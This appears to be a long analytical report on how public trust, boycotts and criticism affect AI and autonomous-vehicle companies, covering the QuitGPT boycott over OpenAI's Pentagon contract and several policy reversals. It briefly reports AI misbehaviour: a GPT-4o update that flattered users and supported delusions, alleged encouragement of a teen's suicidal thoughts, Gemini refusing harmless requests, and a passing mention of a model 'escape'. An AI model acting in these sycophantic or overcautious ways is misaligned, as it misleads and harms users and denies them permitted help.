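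People already distinguished between brands. Autolist polled 1,326 consumers in March and April 2018, after fatal crashes involving Uber and Tesla, and CleanTechnica's *The Most Trusted Company For Self-Driving Tech?* (2018) reported that they trusted Tesla most. But Tesla could have lost a lot of trust and still come first, and a single ranking can't show whether its rivals also lost trust.

The best evidence for the prediction that distrust spreads from one company to others is an accident in San Francisco in early October 2023. A robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian and dragged them 20 feet, and Cruise stopped operating. Waters (2023), in *Cruise’s driverless car accident underlines the risks of AI*, warned that the accident could weaken trust in the whole technology. Wang and Laufer (2025), in *Managing spillover crises in the age of generative AI*, cite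 it as a case where distrust spread to other companies.

Any damage Cruise's accident did to support for autonomous vehicles in San Francisco didn't last. In 2023, the local advocacy group GrowSF found 44% of residents in favour of the vehicles and 51% against. Two years later, GrowSF's *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025) put the figures at 67% and 29%. By then, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had taken over the market, and residents saw its cars every day. The most common reason supporters gave was that the cars drive more safely than humans, according to GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025).

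The timing of the polls weakens this evidence. The earlier one dates from September 2023, just before the accident, and the later one from July 2025, so support could have collapsed and recovered in between. GrowSF also asked about autonomous vehicles without naming Waymo. And Waymo may have succeeded because people who wanted a robotaxi had fewer alternatives once Cruise's cars were off the road, rather than because they thought better of Waymo by comparison.

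Americans in cities where Waymo operates are more accepting of autonomous vehicles than people elsewhere, according to a survey of more than 3,000 consumers reported by InsideEVs. This also fits the prediction, but Waymo may have chosen cities that were already more accepting. In August, Molla (2025) reported in *As Tesla and Google's Waymo move forward with autonomous driving* that about 70% of Americans nationally still said they would not ride in a robotaxi.

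There is less evidence for chatbots. Claude gained users during a boycott of ChatGPT, and trust in the main AI brands has diverged, so some people must distinguish between them. Journalists sometimes confuse them, as when Good Morning America attributed an escape to Anthropic's models in the summer of 2026 that only OpenAI's models had made. A proper test of whether one company's accident affects views of the others would need a poll that asked about each company by name shortly before and after the accident.

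### Who pays for a failure

Spillover means that a company bears only part of the cost of its own failures. Suppose a failure would cost the company C in lost business, cost its competitors S through spillover, and bring them G from customers who switch. A precaution that costs k reduces the probability of the failure by q. The company gains by paying for it if

k < qC

but the industry as a whole gains if

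k < q(C + S − G)

If, for example, C is $30 million, S is $25 million and G is $5 million, a $4 million precaution that cuts the probability of failure by 10 percentage points would save the company $3 million on average. The company therefore wouldn't buy it, although it would save the industry $5 million. This gives competitors a reason to want common standards requiring the precaution. Somebody would also have to enforce those standards, because each company would be better off if the others complied and it didn't.

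If S is instead only $5 million and G is $20 million, the precaution is worth $1.5 million to the industry and still $3 million to the company. Competitors now profit from the failure, so they have no commercial reason to help prevent it, while the company has a stronger motive to be careful because it fears losing customers to them. Neither formula includes the harm to the person under the car, so even the industry's preferred level of safety may be too low.

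How much one developer's failure hurts others probably depends on which developer fails. Borah and Tellis studied online comments about car recalls and found that negative talk about one brand usually spread to its rivals. Tellis told ScienceBlog that the effect was stronger when the brands came from the same country, and the study also found more spillover from a brand that dominated the market. If AI works the same way, a failure by OpenAI would hurt other American developers more than a failure by one of its smaller competitors would.

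After the Tempe crash, Toyota and Nvidia suspended their own road tests while Waymo carried on, CNN (2018) reported. Six days after Herzberg's death, Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, told car dealers that his company's software would likely have avoided the crash, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018). Wang and Laufer similarly advise companies to present a competitor's technical failure as unique to that competitor and to explain how their own technology differs. The study in which participants read that algorithms had little in common suggests that this could work, but those participants were told so by researchers, not by a company selling its own product.

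Wang and Laufer also recommend external certification, which could reconcile the two incentives. It holds companies to a common standard and gives those that meet it a more credible claim to advertise than their own word. But advertising safety is risky. De Freitas (2025) warns in *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand* that people blame a company more for an AI failure if it has overstated what its AI can do. Krafcik's claim about Tempe would have badly embarrassed Waymo if one of its own cars had killed a pedestrian the following week.

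## When users leave: the dispute over OpenAI's Pentagon contract

A company can lose customers to a rival over a disputed decision, even when no AI system has failed. In late February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon on terms close to ones Anthropic had just refused, and for several days people deleted ChatGPT and installed Claude in unusual numbers. There is plenty of data on the first week, but it is much harder to tell whether the protest did OpenAI lasting damage.

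### From Anthropic's refusal to OpenAI's amendment

Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and the military was already using Claude on classified networks. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted the company to let the military use Claude for "all lawful purposes". If it refused, he would end the contract and label Anthropic a national security risk, according to *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

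On Thursday 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive refused to let the company's models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he objected to the surveillance because the government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble these into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to the weapons mainly because he thought current models were too unreliable to run them, though he believed such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence.

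The Pentagon argued that the law should govern how the military uses AI, and that a private company should not dictate terms. On Friday 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months. Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Hours later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had publicly supported Anthropic's limits, announced an agreement between OpenAI and the Pentagon.

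OpenAI explained its decision the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It argued that the military needs strong AI models and said it had wanted to calm the conflict between the government and AI developers. It had asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms, and it opposed the supply-chain label. It also listed three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI would enforce these prohibitions partly by providing the models only through the cloud, with its own safety systems and staff involved.

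The contract language OpenAI published was looser than that list. It allowed "all lawful purposes" and ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which arguably left the Pentagon free to use data bought from brokers. It barred the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or policy already required human control. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the company's claim about surveillance "misleading at best".

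On 2 March OpenAI announced an amendment that prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with commercially acquired data. The company also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. Altman told employees that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". The two sides had not yet formally signed the amendment when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported it. A Pentagon official told Axios that the added language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

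Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the amendment significantly improved the contract's terms on surveillance, but noted that it did not address autonomous weapons. Other legal experts doubted that anyone could enforce the amendment (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*).

Objections also came from within OpenAI. Many employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and one OpenAI researcher, Aidan McLaughlin, wrote publicly that he did not think the deal was worth it. The amendment came only three days after the announcement, so the boycott may have contributed to it, but the staff and the lawyers who had found the gap about purchased data may have contributed too.

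Anthropic received the formal supply-chain letter on 4 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that the letter did not affect the vast majority of customers and that the company would challenge it in court.

### QuitGPT's count of supporters

The QuitGPT boycott campaign began in January 2026, before the Pentagon deal. Its early supporters mainly objected that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to a political committee supporting Trump, and that the immigration agency ICE was screening résumés with a system that ran on an OpenAI model. At that stage organisers counted about 17,000 pledges to cancel, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*.

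QuitGPT claimed much larger totals after the Pentagon deal. Its count was 1.5 million by 2 March, as Farrant (2026) reported in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, and 2.5 million shortly afterwards. By June it was claiming four million. But these totals combine actions that take very different amounts of effort, since a person could be counted for cancelling a subscription, signing up on the website or sharing a post about the boycott. Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* quoted the campaign's explanation that its June figure combined signatures, share counts and "credible app usage data".

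Some commentators treated all of the boycott's reported participants as people who had left ChatGPT. Bhargava (2026), in *The Wildly Effective #QuitGPT Movement May be the Easiest Boycott*, wrote that more than 2.5 million people had chosen to delete ChatGPT and switch to another model. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* correctly described the same number as people who had cancelled, pledged to stop or shared the news. Even if all 2.5 million had left, they would have been about 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

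### The first days in the app data

Deletions and downloads are better evidence than pledges. The most detailed figures come from Sensor Tower, which estimates app use, and Lee (2026) published them in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. The table shows changes in the United States from the day before. A dash means Lee gave no figure.

| | Fri 27 Feb | Sat 28 Feb | Sun 1 Mar | Mon 2 Mar |
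|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls | – | +295% | – | – |
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% | – |
| ChatGPT daily users | – | −13% | −5% | – |
| ChatGPT one-star reviews | – | +775% | +100% | +480% |
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | – | – |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% | – |

The 295% figure is the increase in deletions from Friday to Saturday, not the share of users who left. If 100 of every 100,000 users delete the app on a normal day, a 295% rise would bring that to 395, and the other 99,605 would still have the app.

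Lee compared the 295% with a 9% "uninstall rate" over the previous 30 days. Like the 295%, the 9% measures day-to-day change in uninstalls, but averaged over those 30 days. The comparison caused more confusion. NostraDavid, a commenter on an online forum, mistook the 9% for a share of users and multiplied the two numbers to get 26.55%. If 9% of users deleted ChatGPT every day, only about 6% would still have it after a month.

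Even with that reading, the 9% is a poor guide to what is normal. If deletions grew by 9% every day, they would multiply thirteenfold in 30 days. More likely, they rise and fall, which makes the average percentage change misleading. For instance, a 50% rise followed by a 33% fall returns deletions to their starting level, but the average change is about +8%. Lee's more useful figure is that average daily uninstalls from 28 February to 3 March were 200% higher than in the previous 30 days. In the invented example, that means 300 deletions a day instead of 100, or 800 extra deletions per 100,000 users over the four days.

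Deleting the ChatGPT app doesn't necessarily mean leaving, either. People can still use ChatGPT in a browser, and deleting the app doesn't by itself cancel a paid subscription.

ChatGPT's one-star reviews rose from a very small base. The app received just over 5,000 on Monday, and the reported percentage increases imply roughly 860 on Sunday, 430 on Saturday and 50 on Friday. The widely reported 775% rise on Saturday therefore amounted to fewer than 400 extra reviews, while Monday's 480% rise, which got less attention, amounted to more than 4,000. A few thousand angry people can produce increases this large even for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

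ChatGPT's US daily users fell 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday, but these figures overstate the loss because the falls happened over a weekend. Lee found daily users only 2% below the previous week. Lee also reported that Sunday's visits to the website were 17% lower than a week before, but the comparison date given, 23 February, was a Monday. Some of that gap may be the difference between a working day and a Sunday.

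Claude became the top free app in Apple's US store on 28 February, with ChatGPT second. Claude had been 124th a month earlier, but the dispute doesn't explain the whole climb. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Claude was 42nd before Anthropic ran Super Bowl ads mocking OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT, and that it had stayed in the top ten since. On 2 March, Claude had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

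Sensor Tower estimates that ChatGPT's US downloads fell 5% on 1 March, but Similarweb estimates that they rose 3.67%, to 312,210, according to Digiday's *In graphic detail*. Similarweb put Claude's downloads that day at 185,510, up 69.19%. The nine-point difference between the ChatGPT estimates suggests that small daily changes in either company's figures don't mean much, but both companies show a large increase in Claude's downloads.

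Claude also started from a much smaller audience. Sensor Tower put ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's. Worldwide, Claude's daily users rose 10% on 2 March and ChatGPT's rose 3%. At a ratio of 60 to 1, ChatGPT would have added about 18 users for every one Claude added, even during the boycott. Part of that increase was presumably people returning to work after the weekend, but Claude's growth rates are still a poor guide to ChatGPT's losses.

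Opinion online moved more against OpenAI than towards Anthropic. Pulsar, which analyses online conversation, scored how positively people talked about each company, from 0 to 100. Digiday reports that Anthropic's score rose from 61.2 before the deal to 63.9 after it, while OpenAI's fell from 55.5 to 49.3. As with the tweets about Uber's crash, these scores may have changed because different people were talking.

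### The following months

Deletions stayed high in March and April. Bonifield (2026) reported in The Verge that, by Sensor Tower's estimate, ChatGPT's uninstalls were 413% higher in March than a year earlier and 132% higher in April. These year-over-year figures can't be compared directly with the 295%. They also need adjusting for growth, because an app with more users will have more deletions. ChatGPT's monthly users were up 168% in January and 78% in April, apparently also from a year earlier.

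If ChatGPT had 78% more users and 132% more deletions in April than a year earlier, deletions per user were up about 30% (2.32 divided by 1.78). March's user growth probably lay between the January and April figures, which would make that month's deletions per user two to three times as high as a year before. On this rough calculation, most of the increase had disappeared within two months, and new competitors could account for the rest.

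Surveys can indicate where people went. YouGov (2026) asks Americans who have used generative AI in the past month which tools they would consider, and then which of those they prefer. Between February and July, ChatGPT's share fell by 5.9 points. Google's Gemini gained 6.8 points, Microsoft's Copilot 3.0, and Claude only 0.8.

If the boycott had caused most of ChatGPT's fall, Claude should have gained much more, because it was the product people were contrasting with ChatGPT, and Google had no part in the dispute. This inference is tentative because QuitGPT recommended Gemini as well as Claude, and Gemini's US downloads grew slightly faster than usual that weekend. Claude was also much less well known than ChatGPT, with 59% awareness against 94%, so some people who wanted to leave may have picked an alternative they already knew.

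Still, Gemini had been gaining on ChatGPT well before the backlash over the Pentagon contract. Digiday cites estimates by Apptopia, another app tracker, that ChatGPT's US share among the seven largest chatbot apps fell from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February 2026, while Gemini's rose from 13% to 25%. YouGov's result looks like a continuation of that trend, and YouGov points to Google's product announcements during the period.

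British figures don't support a large move from ChatGPT to Claude either. In a separate UK ranking, YouGov (2026) found that ChatGPT lost 5.0 points between March and July, while Claude lost 4.4 and Gemini gained 4.4. But the March sample may have been little more than 100 people, which would put the margin of error on ChatGPT's March share alone at about 9 points. The comparison also starts after the dispute had begun, so Claude's fall could be a brief surge of interest wearing off.

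YouGov could probably settle much of this, because it has interviewed Americans about these brands every day since mid-January. A sudden drop in the first days of March would suggest that the boycott was responsible, while a steady decline from February to July would suggest competition. But the published ranking compares only the first month with the last, so it doesn't show when the change happened. Morning Consult's figures on trust in the two companies cover a whole year, which is too long a period to separate the two explanations.

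OpenAI's own numbers show continued growth:

| Date | Users | Paying customers |
|---|---|---|
| Late February 2026 | over 900 million a week | over 50 million consumers, plus over 9 million business users |
| End of March | 905 million a week (average for the quarter) | 55 million |
| End of July | over 1 billion "active users" of all OpenAI products | – |
| Early December | about 1.2 billion a week | over 100 million, including business plans |

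OpenAI announced the February figures, which Search Engine Land reported. *OpenAI Had A Negative 122% Non-GAAP Operating Margin In Q1 2026* (Zitron, 2026) relayed the first-quarter figures from The Information, a technology news site. The July figure comes from BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), and the December figures come from *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026).

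Zitron, a persistent critic of OpenAI, concluded that growth had stalled because ChatGPT had 920 million weekly users in February but averaged 905 million over the quarter. Those figures don't prove that users left in March, because March could have matched or beaten February if January's figure was 875 million or lower. The number of paying customers rose from 47 million at the end of 2025 to 55 million at the end of March. Zitron thought cheaper plans had probably helped, so the increase does not reflect loyalty alone.

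The number of paid users grew by about 70% between February and December, which is fast for a company that was the target of a boycott. Some headlines said the number had doubled, but they compared a December count that includes business plans with a February count of 50 million that doesn't. Adding the 9 million business users brings the February total to about 59 million.

OpenAI's revenue rose too, from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, according to Sacra (2026). The company may still have missed its own targets. In April the Wall Street Journal reported that ChatGPT had failed to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and that OpenAI had missed several monthly sales targets in 2026. OpenAI dismissed the story as "prime clickbait". The slowdown began in late 2025, before the boycott, according to SiliconANGLE's *Chip stocks drop on report OpenAI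 missed ChatGPT growth targets* (2026). The Journal linked the missed sales targets to Anthropic's gains among programmers and businesses, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

OpenAI might still have grown faster without the dispute, but any loss was probably small. In *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, Alberto (2026) imagined 10 million free users leaving, a deliberately high number. If one paying subscriber also left for every twenty free users, OpenAI would lose 500,000 subscriptions and about $10 million a month. Over a year, that is 0.4% of its $30 billion revenue target. The calculation leaves out losses that are harder to estimate in dollars, such as employees who resign or candidates who choose Anthropic instead.

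### Why leaving was easy

The historian Rutger Bregman, an early promoter of QuitGPT, argued that the boycotts of Nestlé in 1977 and Bud Light in 2023 worked because they were narrow and easy, with a clear target and good alternatives. These conditions fit what happened to ChatGPT quite well, but two successes chosen by a campaigner can't prove that the conditions matter, because failed boycotts may have met them too.

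Claude could replace ChatGPT for most work, whereas the Keep4o campaigners wanted OpenAI to keep a particular model, which no competitor could sell them. Switching was also easy. Claude had a free version, users posted guides to moving an account, and Anthropic had recently added a feature for importing a chatbot's memory of its user. About one in five chatbot users already had more than one such app installed, according to Alberto.

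Because switching chatbots is easy, the boycott was probably more popular but less harmful to OpenAI. Someone who left in five minutes could return just as quickly. People could also install Claude to show support and keep ChatGPT for work, so a new Claude download did not necessarily mean OpenAI had lost a customer.

The contrast between the companies was unusually visible because Amodei refused the Pentagon on Thursday and Altman reached a deal on Friday. Their stated limits were more alike than the timing suggested, since OpenAI claimed to share both of Anthropic's and Anthropic was willing to supply the military for nearly everything else. Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, thought Anthropic deserved half the blame because its "hype" had encouraged the military to rely on AI systems. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon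 dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* reported her criticism, but it was too complicated for a slogan, whereas people could act on "Cancel ChatGPT" without reading a contract.

In the same week, Anthropic loosened one of its safety commitments, dropping a promise to pause training more powerful models if it could not guarantee that they were safe. Few people outside the industry seemed to mind. Digiday suggested that the public was responding to the visible dispute rather than to policy details it could not see.

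The dropped promise arguably mattered at least as much as the wording of one military contract, since it concerned every future model the company trains. But the change was technical, there was no public confrontation, and nobody offered customers a simple way to object. A user who had left ChatGPT for Claude on principle that weekend would also have had to go back or find a third chatbot.

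## What companies change under pressure, and whether the change lasts

OpenAI's amended Pentagon contract is hard to credit to any one group of critics, but other policy reversals are easier to study. In a policy reversal, a developer withdraws or changes a product, rule or contract after public criticism. The developer usually publishes a statement that gives the date of the change and a reason for it.

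The table compares six reversals. The times run from the first widespread criticism to the company's announcement of a change. They are approximate, because criticism rarely starts on a single day.

| Case | Trigger | Who applied the pressure | Time to change | What changed | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | Leak about AI for military drone footage | Employees | About 3 months | No further Maven contracts; pledge not to build AI weapons | Google dropped the pledge in February 2025 |
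| Google, Gemini images, 2024 | Historically false pictures of people | Users, conservative critics, Elon Musk | 1 day | No images of people | Images returned after 6 months, with new limits |
| OpenAI, flattering GPT-4o update, 2025 | ChatGPT praised almost anything | Users, AI experts, former executives | 2 to 3 days | Return to the previous version | Yes |
| OpenAI, removal of GPT-4o, 2025 | GPT-5 replaced it without notice | Users | About 1 day | GPT-4o came back for paying users | For 6 months |
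| OpenAI, Sora 2, 2025 | Videos of famous characters and people | Studios, agencies, actors, families of the dead | 3 days for characters, 3 weeks for voices and likenesses | Permission first, instead of objection afterwards | Until OpenAI closed the app in 2026 |
| xAI, Grok images, 2026 | Sexualised edits of photographs of real people | Victims, governments, regulators | About 2 weeks | Ban on such edits | Only partly effective |

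### Google's pledge on weapons

In September 2017 Google took a contract under Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Leaks made the contract public in March 2018, and the next month more than 4,000 employees signed a petition against it, according to AI News (2018). They wanted Google to stop the work and promise never again to "build warfare technology". *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported that dozens resigned in May. On 1 June a Google executive reportedly told staff that the company would not seek to extend the project, according to the Arms Control Association.

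The employees got much of what they had asked for. On 7 June Google published AI principles and said it would not use AI for weapons or to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". But it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, according to AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018). It also refused to break the existing contract. Greene (2018), the head of its cloud business, wrote in *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud* that "Google Cloud honors its contracts" and promised only that Google would not seek more Maven work. Greene added that Google had seen the need for principles when it first considered the contract, so by the company's account the petition was not the only reason for them.

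The pledge lasted almost six years and eight months. AFP's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported that Google rewrote its principles on 4 February 2025 and removed the commitments on weapons and surveillance. Google's *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the new principles, does not mention the old pledge. Its two main reasons for the rewrite are that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that democracies should lead a global competition over it. The campaign group EPIC called the change a broken promise in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025).

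On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon named Google among eight companies that had agreed to provide AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I feel ashamed of my work"), a Chinese account of a BBC report by 王 (2026), reports that the Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose", and that the contract rules out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons only when they lack appropriate human oversight and control.

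Some employees fought this deal too, and lost. Alex Turner, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, recalls in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* appealing to senior colleagues to stop it, and says senior management insisted that Google wouldn't cave. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in October over the military contracts. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who left the same month, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto how the Pentagon used its AI.

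The contract stayed in place, but Liguori did win a smaller concession. Liguori had told the BBC that departing staff were, in principle, forbidden to criticise Google for life. By early November, the protest had helped to force Google to reverse its gagging of former staff, according to Breese (2026) in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*.

Google employees made much the same demand in 2018 and in 2026, with opposite results. The most likely explanation is that Google had more to lose by refusing in 2026. In 2018, Greene could describe Maven as "a limited contract". By 2026, seven other companies had accepted similar terms, and the government had just labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing them. But a lot else changed at Google in those eight years, including who worked there.

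### Switching off and repairing

At the start of February 2024, Google began letting its chatbot, Gemini, make pictures of people. On 21 February, users began sharing Gemini pictures that showed America's Founding Fathers as people of colour. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Google, called Gemini "woke" and "racist". The next morning, Google paused the feature and promised an improved version "soon" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*).

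A day later, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained the errors in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people, because a user anywhere in the world might ask for a picture of a football player, but it had failed to exclude requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

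Google had said image generation of people would return "soon", but it took six months. Google's *New in Gemini*, from August 2024, announced that the feature would return first for paying customers writing in English. It returned with a new image model and a ban on realistic pictures of identifiable people and on any pictures of children. Free users got the feature later, according to 9to5Google. A company can switch off a feature in a day because it can do so without first understanding the fault.

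Google kept the policy behind the pictures. Gemini's product lead said during the row that the company would go on showing a variety of people when a request didn't specify whom to show, and would adjust only the historical cases. Google gave way to critics of the false pictures, but not to those who objected to its aim of representing everyone.

OpenAI acted nearly as fast in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It also published an unusually full account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). According to that account, the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) reported that users, AI experts and former executives complained, some because the model had supported outright delusions. Late on Sunday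 OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

User feedback had also helped cause the problem. OpenAI had begun training the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and people tend to reward agreement. In a trial before the release, a small group of users seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but the company trusted the trial and released it. Users had approved of the flattery when judging individual answers but objected once they saw screenshots of its overall effect, so a company that promises to listen to its users still has to decide which of these reactions to follow.

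OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when the metrics looked good, and tell users about changes in advance, even "subtle" ones. Outsiders can't easily check the first two promises. The third looked weak three months later, when OpenAI took GPT-4o away from most users on the day it launched the replacement.

### Keep4o

GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model on 7 August 2025. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Within hours, thousands of people were protesting GPT-4o's removal, many of them on X under the hashtag #Keep4o. OpenAI gave in within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, and brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying customers.

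Two papers from 2026 examine what the protesters wrote. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers the 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August. They came from 381 accounts, and the ten busiest accounts wrote 28% of them. Two people read every post and marked it against ten categories, grouped into practical reliance on GPT-4o and emotional attachment to it. About 13% of the posts described relying on it for work or other practical purposes, and 27% described an emotional attachment. Both figures include the 6% of posts that described both. About two-thirds of the posts fitted none of the categories.

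People in the second group saw the model as a particular individual. One user had a companion called Rui and believed Rui could not exist on GPT-5. Lai thinks this explains why so few talked of moving to a competitor. Unhappy customers can usually leave or complain, but people who believe a friend exists only in one company's product can only complain.

Lai then asked why private disappointment became a public campaign, and suspected that the cause was the loss of choice. To test this, Lai used lists of words and phrases to score each post from 0 to 3 on how strongly it described losing a choice. A post scored 1 if it mentioned a sudden change, 2 if it said users could no longer choose, and 3 if it used words of force such as "forced" or "yanked away". Lai used other lists to identify two kinds of protest, one about rights and consent and the other about grief and betrayal.

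| Language about lost choice | Posts | Protest about rights | Protest about grief or betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or only a sudden change (0–1) | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Choice removed (2) | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Force (3) | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

Posts that used the language of force were more than three times as likely as the others to mention rights, but no more likely to express grief. Lai concludes that removing users' choice turned individual complaints into a collective protest about rights. This fits the psychological theory of reactance, according to which people resist more when someone openly takes away a freedom.

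The idea is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The 51.6% is 16 of 31 posts, which gives a confidence interval of about 35% to 68%, and Lai calls the result suggestive. The study also compares different posts instead of tracking individuals from complaint to protest, so people who already thought in terms of rights may have chosen stronger words.

Unless the software prevented it, the word lists could also have counted one phrase on both sides of the comparison, because Lai's examples include "removed without consent" as a phrase about force and "consent" as a word about rights. The lists also missed most of the posts that human readers scored 2 or 3. They gave 72 posts those scores, whereas the published accuracy figures imply that the readers did so for about 340. Repeating the test with the readers' own scores would be a much better check.

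The second paper, Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), covers a longer period and many more people. Wu collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model related to the one in dispute, sorted the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to classify. Of these, 27,560 (48%) made at least one demand, and a post could count towards up to three.

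| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain its decisions and answer for them | 46.3% |
| Restore or keep GPT-4o | 42.1% |
| Stop interfering with how the model behaves | 20.8% |
| Let users choose their model | 19.8% |
| Stop stigmatising the people who use it | 12.9% |
| Respect the rights and welfare of users or of AI | 12.2% |
| Give fair notice and an adequate replacement | 11.6% |
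| Preserve the model for the long term | 3.5% |
| Other demands | 1.4% |
| Compensate users | 1.1% |

Keeping GPT-4o was only the second most common demand, and most posts that demanded it also asked for something else. When people gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style and the quality of its answers, and 29% users' rights. Only 2.3% of all classified posts were mainly about alternatives, which supports Lai's point that few protesters were planning to leave.

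These shares are provisional. Wu has so far checked only the sorting of reasons, by comparing how five AI models and one human reader sorted 200 posts. They agreed moderately well. Nobody has yet checked the sorting of demands. The average account posted about ten times, so the shares of posts may differ from the shares of people who gave each reason or made each demand.

### When users want the riskier model

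The Keep4o campaigners wanted OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o, a model that others thought unsafe. OpenAI had withdrawn a flattering update to the model in April, and Adam Raine's parents blame GPT-4o for encouraging their son's suicidal thoughts. When discussing ChatGPT's safety, OpenAI said GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o partly by reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". In November 2025, a member of OpenAI's technical staff wrote that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon.

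In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI presented this as a safety measure, but many of the people it was meant to protect saw it as an intrusion. The third most common demand Wu identified, to stop interfering with the model's behaviour, includes objections to this switching.

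Their view deserves some weight. Two of the people Lai quotes wrote that GPT-4o had helped them when they felt depressed, and that OpenAI had taken it away overnight. Their posts can't show whether the model did more good than harm overall, since people it harmed had less reason to post under the hashtag. But they do show that public pressure can push developers to be less cautious. The complaints about Gemini also worked against a precaution, Google's attempt to prevent biased pictures.

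OpenAI retired GPT-4o for good on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) had announced this 15 days earlier, saying that newer models now offered the warmth users had missed and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates demand, because only paying customers could still choose the model. If half of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users opened it on a given day, 0.1% of them would be 450,000 people, which is still a small minority at nearly 1% of its paying consumers.

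The protest in February was larger than the one in August. Wu found that posting over the eight months peaked around GPT-4o's retirement. OpenAI still retired the model, although it kept a version available to programmers, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. In August, a sudden change had upset paying customers who had nothing comparable to move to. By February most of them had moved, and the smaller group that hadn't protested more loudly. OpenAI seems to have given more weight to how much people used the model than to how much they posted about it.

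The August protest led OpenAI to give users two weeks' notice, instead of none, when it retired the model again. OpenAI also says that users' complaints directly shaped the personality settings in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

### Rights holders and regulators

OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app, on 30 September 2025. The app required living people's consent before they could appear in a video, but it allowed characters from films and cartoons unless the owners objected. Users immediately filled the app with videos of famous characters. On 3 October, Sam Altman wrote that owners would get more detailed control, closer to the consent rule for living people, and that OpenAI hoped to share revenue with them.

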